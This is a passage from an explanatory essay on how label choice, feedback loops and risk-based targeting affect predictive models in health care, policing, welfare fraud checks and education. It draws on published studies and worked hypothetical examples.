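The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. In that data set, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. They planned to build on this work in a later version of the product. The reduction is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity in scores, though it doesn't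 show how much healthier patients would be under the new label.

### The case for predicting cost

Cost is the right label for an insurer that needs to budget for next year's bills, and this model predicted it well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since one aim of the programme was to reduce spending. The choice was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used models of this kind, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

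The defence is weaker when an insurer uses the predictions to allocate nurses' time. A patient who needs dialysis may cost a great deal whatever a nurse does. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that care-management programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even an insurer that cared only about money would have a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. In the experiment, using that label also raised the Black share of the top group by about half. Whether the programme would prevent those costs depends on its treatment effects, which none of these predictions measure.

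Low spending may also mean that a patient can't get to a clinic. An insurer that interprets it as low need will leave that patient without help.

### Diagnoses depend on who sees a doctor

The number of chronic conditions was a better label than cost, but a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients in the audit made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so the count may have missed more of their illness.

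In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) looked at what predicts a recorded stroke. The top predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. A colonoscopy or a benign lump probably doesn't cause a stroke, but people with these entries in their records have all been to a doctor.

For a stroke to appear in the data, the patient has to seek care, and a doctor has to suspect a stroke, order the right test and record the result. People who see doctors about minor complaints are more likely to have their strokes recorded. The label therefore reflects who uses health care as well as who has strokes. If a hospital used a model trained on this label to decide whom to test, it could give too many tests to frequent patients and too few to people who tend not to seek care.

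*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, a later draft paper by Philip and Ozkaya (2024), found that strokes in Florida hospitals were about twice as likely to go undiagnosed in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. Philip and Ozkaya could measure this because it's possible to infer afterwards that a patient had a stroke, even if the first doctor missed it. A designer who knew this could build a better stroke label, but Philip and Ozkaya describe this possibility as unique to strokes, so the method may not work for other diseases.

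### Arrests and offences

Courts and parole boards use risk-assessment tools to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. These tools usually predict arrest, since nobody has a complete record of crimes. Ample evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, so researchers have often tested the tools on arrests for violence instead, because they believed these were less biased.

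*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this belief using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of incidents with a White offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36 against 19 per cent) and small for rape (27 against 25 per cent).

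Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

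Suppose two men, one in each city, both have a 40 per cent chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. At these arrest rates, the man in Memphis has about a 10 per cent chance of arrest and the man in Nashville about 22 per cent. A tool that predicted arrest perfectly would rate the man in Nashville as about twice the risk. A tool trained on arrests may also underestimate the danger from people likely to commit rape, because few rapes lead to an arrest.

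Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Different recording practices could also contribute, and how much each factor matters can't be determined from the data. The records also leave out unreported crimes. According to a national survey, people reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019.

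This uncertainty makes the label hard to correct. A designer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate offending by Black people might adjust scores for violent crime in the wrong direction. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a correction that ignores how race, offending and arrest are related could make disparities worse.

### Mistakes and fraud in benefit claims

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since 2021–22 to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. An advance helps new claimants pay their bills before their first regular payment. According to DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances* model, the model's purpose is to identify requests at higher risk of fraud. A caseworker reviews the requests the model flags.

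Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish from a claim. Coston, citing newspaper reports, writes that the department's label was whether a claim contained any inaccuracy, so it included honest mistakes. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* cites a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, and says instead that the department trained the model on past claimants' data and fraud referrals. A referral shows only that somebody suspected fraud, so either label would be an imperfect measure of it.

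Honest mistakes could distort the scores considerably. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 claims in each of two groups are fraudulent. Another 20 in the first group and 60 in the second contain honest mistakes, perhaps because people in the second group have more complicated circumstances. The label would then mark 3 per cent of claims in the first group and 7 per cent in the second. A model that predicted this label accurately would give the second group more than twice the average score of the first, although both groups commit fraud equally often.

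Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. The disparities alone don't prove the label is at fault, because fraud rates might differ between groups. Separating the two explanations would require a sample of claims in which investigators had distinguished deception from error.

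The department has since become more open about the model. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that it promised to publish its analyses of bias after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025*, the department argues that the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. The direct savings look small by comparison. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department puts them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. It adds that wider improvements in its controls prevented considerably more fraud.

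DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimates that fraud and error made up between £0 and £60 million of that. Because the estimate combines the two, it can't show how much of the money went to people who meant to deceive.

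## What happens when past decisions shape the data and the model shapes the next ones?

Historical records show how people fared under the decisions made at the time. A model trained on those records can predict accurately and still be a bad guide to new decisions, even if its label is as reliable as a record of deaths. Once an organisation acts on the model's predictions, those predictions also affect the next set of records, creating a feedback loop. A hospital may then go on trusting a model that harms patients, and police may keep finding crime mainly where they already look for it.

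### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule-learning system produced a surprising rule, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

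Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But when the researchers asked about the rule, the project's doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

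Suppose 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home, but only 5 per cent die with intensive care. (These figures are invented. In one of the project's real data sets, about 11 per cent of all patients died.) The records contain only the 5 per cent death rate, because hospitals gave these patients intensive care. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for the next asthmatic patient is right as long as the hospital keeps giving such patients intensive care. If a doctor sends the patient home because the predicted risk is low, the risk becomes 20 per cent.

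Testing the model on more of the same records can't reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data received intensive care too. In later slides, Caruana (2022) points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by reproducing such patterns. He considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

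The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to try on patients. Logistic regression had picked up the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers also knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, but they were more worried about patterns they hadn't noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have scored them as low-risk too.

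Caruana and colleagues later built a more readable model from one of the project's data sets, training it on 9,847 patients and testing it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

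One suggested repair is to delete the asthma term. The model then no longer treats asthma as lowering the risk, but this doesn't show how risky it would be to send an asthmatic patient home, since hospitals seldom did that. Another suggestion is for experts to redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk. The size of the increase then comes from medical judgement instead of the data.

Past decisions can also change how well a label measures need. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-analysed the hospital data in which cost stood in for illness. Cost wrongly indicated high need in 64 per cent of low-need cases among patients enrolled in the care-management programme, compared with 37 per cent among those outside it. Cost missed high need much less often among enrolled patients (13 per cent against 39). This may be because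 enrolled patients had closer medical supervision and therefore higher bills for the same level of need. If the hospital retrained its model on these bills, high scores would partly reflect its earlier choice of whom to enrol.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals often keep checking a model's accuracy after they start using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this check can miss serious harm. In their terms, a model can be both self-fulfilling (its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment) and harmful (some group of patients does worse than under the old policy).

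The main example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for patients with the longest expected survival, so researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

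The paper gives no numbers for this example, so these are invented. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 per cent for those with fast tumours. The model learns from the old records and predicts survival of 60 per cent for slow tumours and 40 per cent for fast ones. The centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 per cent.

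| | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone had treatment | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients without predicting how much each would benefit from treatment. Those it ranks lower are already more likely to die. When their treatment is withdrawn, twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the gap in mortality between lower-ranked and higher-ranked patients has widened.

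The centre could have found a mismatch by checking calibration, which is whether predicted rates match actual ones. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent did. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment has no effect, so a useful model also loses its calibration.

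A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose nobody at a clinic takes cholesterol medicine, and a model correctly predicts that 20 per cent of 1,000 high-risk patients and 5 per cent of 1,000 low-risk patients will have heart attacks. The clinic treats the high-risk group, and that group's heart attack rate falls to 10 per cent. There are 100 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' rates are now closer. Managers who looked only at AUC might withdraw the model.

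These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated either everybody or nobody. In simulations with the same set-up, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations make the problem plausible but don't show how common it is. The closest real practice that van Amsterdam and colleagues mention is in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They don't report evidence that these scores have harmed anyone. They note that guidance from the American and European medicines regulators has focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would not reliably catch the harm in their example.

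### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In an external test that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, puts the model's AUC at 0.63, with only 12 per cent of its positive predictions correct. AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a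 Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The first version's use of antibiotics as a predictor may partly explain the poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order may correctly identify a sepsis patient without giving the doctor any new information. An accuracy test that counts every score before the formal onset of sepsis would still treat that score as a correct prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether predictions come before or after signs that clinicians have recognised the condition.

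Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the first version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so its performance didn't simply reflect what staff already suspected.

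Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. In Oregon, though, about a quarter of these patients' alerts gave essentially no advance warning. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients developed sepsis, and the rest were false alarms. The study left out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet.

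The new version was already sending alerts during the study, so the alerts could have affected which patients counted as sepsis cases. To count, a patient needed signs of organ damage plus a culture and antibiotics, both of which staff order. An alert might prompt staff to order them for a patient who would otherwise not have counted, making the alert look correct. It might also lead to early treatment that prevents the organ damage, in which case a useful alert would look like a false alarm. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, which is some evidence against a large effect in either direction, although the two effects could partly cancel out.

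Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the second possibility for the 2021 results as well. A model can lose accuracy because it helps patients, so a low AUC alone doesn't prove that it failed them. They offer no evidence that this happened with Epic's model, and it seems unlikely to explain all the missed cases. Measuring patients' outcomes would be more informative. Liu and colleagues cite before-and-after comparisons that indicated lower mortality with a different sepsis warning system, though other changes at a hospital can affect such comparisons.

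By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Predictive policing software uses past records to suggest where officers should patrol. Arrests already measure crime unevenly, and patrols make this worse because officers can only record what they see in the places they go.

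In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal crime, but because of past patrols, police have recorded 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the officers record one offence wherever they go.

| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 100 days | 160 | 40 | 80% |
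| After 1,000 days | 1,060 | 40 | 96% |
| After 1,000 days, if residents of each district also report one offence a day | 2,060 | 1,040 | 66% |

The software sends officers to area A because it predicts they will find crime there, and every day they do. Nobody learns that they would have found just as much in area B, because the software doesn't send them there.

Splitting patrols in proportion to the records is gentler, but it doesn't correct the original error. Over 100 days, A would get 60 patrols and B 40. Officers would add 60 records for A and 40 for B, leaving A's share at 60 per cent. If A really had slightly more crime than B, its share would slowly grow until it received nearly all the patrols, far more than the difference in crime could justify.

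In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) use a mathematical model to prove why software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. They also find that residents' reports weaken the loop but don't remove it, as in the last row of the table. They remedy this by changing the data that go into the software so that it can learn the true rates. In the example with proportional patrols, dividing new records by patrol days would give one offence a day in both districts. This would not work if every patrol went to A, because B would have no patrol days to divide by.

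The best-known application to a real city is a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing product, on past drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, according to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). The chapter also describes how new arrests there become training data and increase over-policing.

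Lum and Isaac used real Oakland records but simulated the deployment, and Ensign and colleagues also studied a model of policing. Their work makes a strong case that the loop can occur, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a working police force. Officers may ignore the software, or their presence may deter crime in A, which would leave them less to record there and weaken the loop.

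### Retraining and stable points

Regularly retraining a model to keep up with changing data can make a harmful policy permanent. In the radiotherapy example, the centre would notice that the prediction for fast tumours was too high and retrain the model on the new records. The model would then predict 20 per cent survival for these patients, which is still below the 50 per cent cut-off. The centre would continue to withhold radiotherapy and 20 per cent would survive, so the model would be perfectly calibrated and every later round of retraining would reproduce it.

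Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such cases in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is about. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ* itself produces:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ*)

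A performative optimum is the model with the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, D(θ). Loss is whatever the designers train the model to minimise, usually prediction error. Finding the optimum means accounting for how each possible model would change the data.

Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data don't react too strongly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the condition fails, retraining isn't guaranteed to converge. Perdomo and colleagues also show that under further assumptions, every stable point is close to a performative optimum.

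*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible model, even by the designers' own measure of loss. This can happen when ε is more than half of γ/β, which includes cases where retraining reliably converges, so convergence does not guarantee a good model.

A made-up bus company owns 16 buses, and running n of them costs n²/2 thousand pounds a month. People use a frequent service more, so each bus's monthly takings are £750 times the number of buses in service. The company's planning model leaves out this effect. Each month it treats the latest takings per bus as fixed and chooses the number of buses that would make the most profit.

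| Month | Buses in service | Takings per bus | Profit the model expected | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | £12,000 | – | £64,000 |
| 2 | 12 | £9,000 | £72,000 | £36,000 |
| 3 | 9 | £6,750 | £40,500 | £20,250 |

With takings of £12,000 per bus, 12 buses would have been more profitable than 16. But the cut drives passengers away, and the model then makes another cut. If loss is negative profit, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so retraining converges. The stable point is no buses and no profit, the worst result available. A manager who knew that passengers give up on infrequent buses would have kept all 16.

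The radiotherapy model has a different fault, which is that its loss, squared prediction error, measures only how well it predicts deaths. The average error is 0.24 when everyone has treatment and the model predicts 60 and 40 per cent. It falls to 0.20 once the centre withholds treatment and retrains, because a group in which 80 per cent die is easier to predict. Here the stable point is also the performative optimum, yet it is the worse policy for patients. Finding the optimum would have helped the bus company because its loss was its actual goal.

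*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how to keep learning about the alternatives by holding out some patients from the treatment a model recommends and recording what happens to them. Caruana and colleagues warn that it's usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. That objection is strong if holding out an asthmatic patient means sending them home, but weaker at the cancer centre, where the held-out patients would continue to receive radiotherapy. Their 40 per cent survival rate would show the doctors how much the new policy was reducing survival.

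## Are the people at highest risk the ones who gain most from help?

The people at highest risk of a bad outcome don't always gain most from help, because some of them have problems that the help on offer can't solve. An organisation that ranks people by predicted risk may therefore spend its money on those who get little out of it, even if every prediction is correct. Experiments with customers, students and patients include examples of this. Ranking by risk is still sensible in some settings, particularly when the aim is to reach whoever is worst off.

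### Two groups of tenants

A hypothetical charity has enough money to help 100 tenants who are behind on their rent. In one group of 100 tenants, 60 per cent will lose their homes without help, and help lowers this to 58 per cent. In another group of 100, help lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. Helping the first group prevents 2 evictions, and helping the second prevents 10. A model that predicts the risk of eviction perfectly would still rank the first group higher.

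Each tenant's benefit is the risk without help, r, multiplied by the share of that risk that help removes, k:

benefit = r × k

In the first group, risk (r) is 0.6 and the share of that risk that help removes (k) is about 0.03. In the second, r is 0.3 and k is about 0.33, so the second group gains more from help. If k were the same for everyone, ranking tenants by risk would give the same list as ranking them by benefit. Because the first group's risk is twice as high, it would gain more if its k were over half the second group's, but its k is only about a tenth as large.

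Past records may not contain r at all. As with the asthmatic pneumonia patients, they may show only how people fared with help.

### Customers who might leave

Many companies predict which customers are likely to cancel and send them an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in field experiments. According to *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023), choosing customers by their predicted risk of leaving worked considerably worse in these experiments than choosing them by the retention programme's estimated effect on them.

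An offer can also drive customers away. In a separate study, discussed in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, Ascarza and two colleagues found that campaigns to keep customers frequently had the opposite effect. One lesson in the interview is not to remind customers that they have options. In the formula, k is negative for customers whom an offer drives away, and a higher risk makes the expected damage larger.

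### Reminders about student aid

American students have to renew their federal financial aid application every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, sent emails and text messages to randomly chosen community-college students who had not yet renewed. The other students got only the college's usual emails. The reminders increased the share who filed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017, when the experiment covered 25,167 students, and from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018.

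Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to ask which students a college should remind if it could contact only half of them. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could test any rule by comparing, among the students it would pick, those who had received reminders with those who hadn't. They built each rule on one part of the data and tested it on another. The table shows the benefit each rule would have achieved, as a share of the benefit of reminding everyone.

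| Which half of the students the college reminds | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated by a causal forest | About 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of filing | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked less well than reminding students chosen at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because students who are very unlikely to file are also hard to persuade. For example, reminders had less effect on students who had already dropped out when the messages went out.

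The causal forest estimates the effect of reminders directly. It repeatedly divides students into groups so that the effect differs as much as possible between groups, then combines thousands of these divisions. The most successful rule was simpler. It started with each student's predicted chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount.

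Suppose a reminder multiplies a student's odds of filing by 1.5. A student with a 50 per cent chance of filing has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. The same reminder raises a 5 per cent chance to about 7 per cent and a 95 per cent chance to about 97 per cent. So the student in the middle gains 10 percentage points and the other two gain about 2 each. This rule put students with middling chances first and those with the lowest chances last.

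Better targeting brought only a small practical gain in this case, as Athey and colleagues acknowledge. Reminders are cheap, and the researchers found no sign that any students reacted badly, so the college could have reminded everyone. The same targeting mistake would matter more with expensive help, such as a personal tutor.

### Whose blood pressure to lower

Doctors tend to assume that high-risk patients benefit most from treatment. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) tested this assumption on 10,672 people from two randomised trials. The trials had assigned each person a target of below 120 or below 140 for systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading. The researchers used a causal forest to estimate how much the lower target would reduce each person's chance of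 cardiovascular disease over three years.

The researchers compared the conventional approach with treating everyone whose estimated benefit was above zero. *The High-benefit Approach*, a later review by Inoue, describes the conventional approach as treating people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more. In UCLA's account of the study, Inoue says that choosing patients by estimated benefit improved health across the population, and that many people without high blood pressure benefited from lowering theirs.

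The evidence that benefits differ is less direct than in the student-aid experiment. One of the two trials found that intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 25 per cent on average. If it cut everyone's risk by a quarter, k would be 0.25 for all patients, and treating those at highest risk first would be right. According to *The High-benefit Approach*, the trial's original analysis found no significant differences in effect between demographic groups, and differences appeared only in later analyses. Blood pressure is also a crude measure of cardiovascular risk, since an older smoker with a reading of 125 may be in more danger than a healthy young adult with 135. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a blood pressure cut-off than against ranking patients by their overall risk.

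### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 and their school to predict whether the pupil will finish high school on time. Counsellors use the predictions mainly to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. The system predicted well by the usual standards, with an AUC of 0.80.

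The researchers then tested whether the risk labels affected graduation. The system labels a pupil high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, is below 78.5 per cent. Pupils just above and just below that line are almost alike, but only those below it get the label and priority for help such as tutoring. Comparing these groups suggested that the label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. Changing a pupil's label from low to moderate risk seemed to add about 2 points, and that interval also included zero.

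A 5-point increase would be a large benefit, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no benefit. The main estimate comes from 1,888 pupils near the cutoff, so it can't show how much the label helped those with much lower scores. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance or money to respond to a warning with useful help.

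Trials of similar systems elsewhere had mixed results. In one described by Perdomo and colleagues, about half of 73 schools in the Midwest adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report that a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found a 7-point rise in graduation. That programme used both data and a set procedure for advising students, so the trial measured their combined effect.

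Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11 per cent of pupils that the first model rated least likely to graduate on time, 61 per cent did. For the second model, the figure was 68 per cent. If help adds 5 percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating, helping 1,000 pupils produces 50 extra graduates, whichever model is used to choose them.

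This argument depends on help adding the same number of points for both groups. If it removed the same share of risk instead, say an eighth, the individual list would produce about 49 extra graduates and the school list 40. Perdomo and colleagues found no evidence that effects varied between the groups of pupils they checked, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out such differences. They also point out that pupils on the school list might gain more, because they had better attendance and test scores and so may have been closer to graduating and easier to help.

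A school-level list misses struggling pupils in good schools, but it allows for help that only a whole school can receive, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's 500 or so high schools account for 10 per cent of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools or districts would be a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. He and his colleagues warn against applying the lesson without further research to places whose social make-up and geography may be very different, such as New York City.

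### When a prediction is enough

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that some decisions require only a prediction. For example, a council deciding whether to grit the roads tonight needs to know whether they will freeze. Gritting doesn't change the weather, and the council already knows what grit does on ice, so it doesn't need an experiment to estimate the effect.

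Deciding which tenants to help is different because the charity doesn't know how much difference its help will make. If it can't estimate these effects well, it might reasonably rank tenants by risk. Estimating them is hard even with good data. Athey and colleagues had a randomised experiment with about 25,000 students, and their causal forest still exaggerated how much the effects varied. In a simulation with half as many students, its estimates did comparatively worse when effects varied only a little.

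A good estimate may also not influence decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme would probably help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

If a charity knows its help works for nearly everyone, risk is a good guide to benefit. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) study this kind of case mathematically in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, assuming that helping a better-off person never does more good than helping a worse-off one. Under this assumption, waiting for more accurate predictions can do harm. Another six months of rent records would improve the charity's prediction for each tenant, but by then the tenants at highest risk, who are the easiest to identify, may already have lost their homes, leaving the charity with tenants who are harder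 to rank. Shirali and colleagues find that acting early makes most sense when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

### Priority for the worst-off

Some organisations want to reach the people in greatest need even if they could prevent more bad outcomes elsewhere. In the invented example, preferring the first group of tenants means valuing each eviction prevented there more than five prevented in the second group. The charity can learn from experiments that the ratio is five, but whether to accept it is a moral choice.

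In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) take the aim to be finding the worst-off people, and measure a system by the share of them it finds. They ask whether an agency would find more of them by improving its predictions or by examining more people. Their basic model assumes that outcomes and prediction errors are both normally distributed.

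Suppose that an agency wants to find the worst-off 20 per cent of jobseekers, can interview 20 per cent, and has a model that explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The paper's formula then gives these results:

| Policy | Share of the worst-off it finds |
|---|---|
| Current model, interview 20% of jobseekers | 44% |
| Better model that explains 45% of the variation, interview 20% | 54% |
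| Current model, interview 40% | 69% |

Doubling the number of interviews adds about 25 points, while the better model adds about 11, so the agency should hire more interviewers unless doing so costs more than about 2.4 times as much as the better model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that small improvements in prediction matter most in two cases: when a model explains almost none of the variation, or when it explains nearly all of it and the agency can examine exactly as many people as it wants to find. They reached similar conclusions when they analysed records for hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

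Finding people is only useful if the agency can then do something for them. The model assumes that interviewing the wrong person does no harm, and it doesn't estimate how much anyone gains from being found. An agency that used it to choose tenants in the first group would still prevent only two evictions. To take the worst-off into account, Athey and colleagues suggest either giving their outcomes more weight when choosing whom to help, or using the estimated effects to see whom the current help isn't working for and designing something better for them. The second seems more promising for tenants whose risk falls from 60 to 58 per cent.

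### What somebody has to know about the field

Designers can judge whether risk is a good guide to benefit only if they know why people are at high risk and which of those causes the help can remove. A reminder helps a student who has forgotten a deadline, but not one who has decided to leave college. Staff in a financial-aid office probably know both kinds of student, but a model that predicts who will file for aid may give both students the same score. Doctors may have good biological reasons to expect a drug to remove a similar share of risk in most patients, in which case those at highest risk gain most and should be treated first.

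Designers also need to know whether the action can backfire, as offers to customers did, and whether there is enough help for everyone who needs it. If school counsellors have no time for the pupils already on their list, a more accurate list won't raise graduation rates much.

Experience can suggest the wrong answer, though. Athey and colleagues note that, before the student-aid experiment, people could have argued plausibly for first reminding either the students least likely to file or those most likely to. Reminding the most likely filers turned out to work well, and at some budgets it beat the causal forest. Without a randomised comparison, the college would have had no reliable way to choose between the two approaches.

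## When can a quick measure stand in for a slow result?

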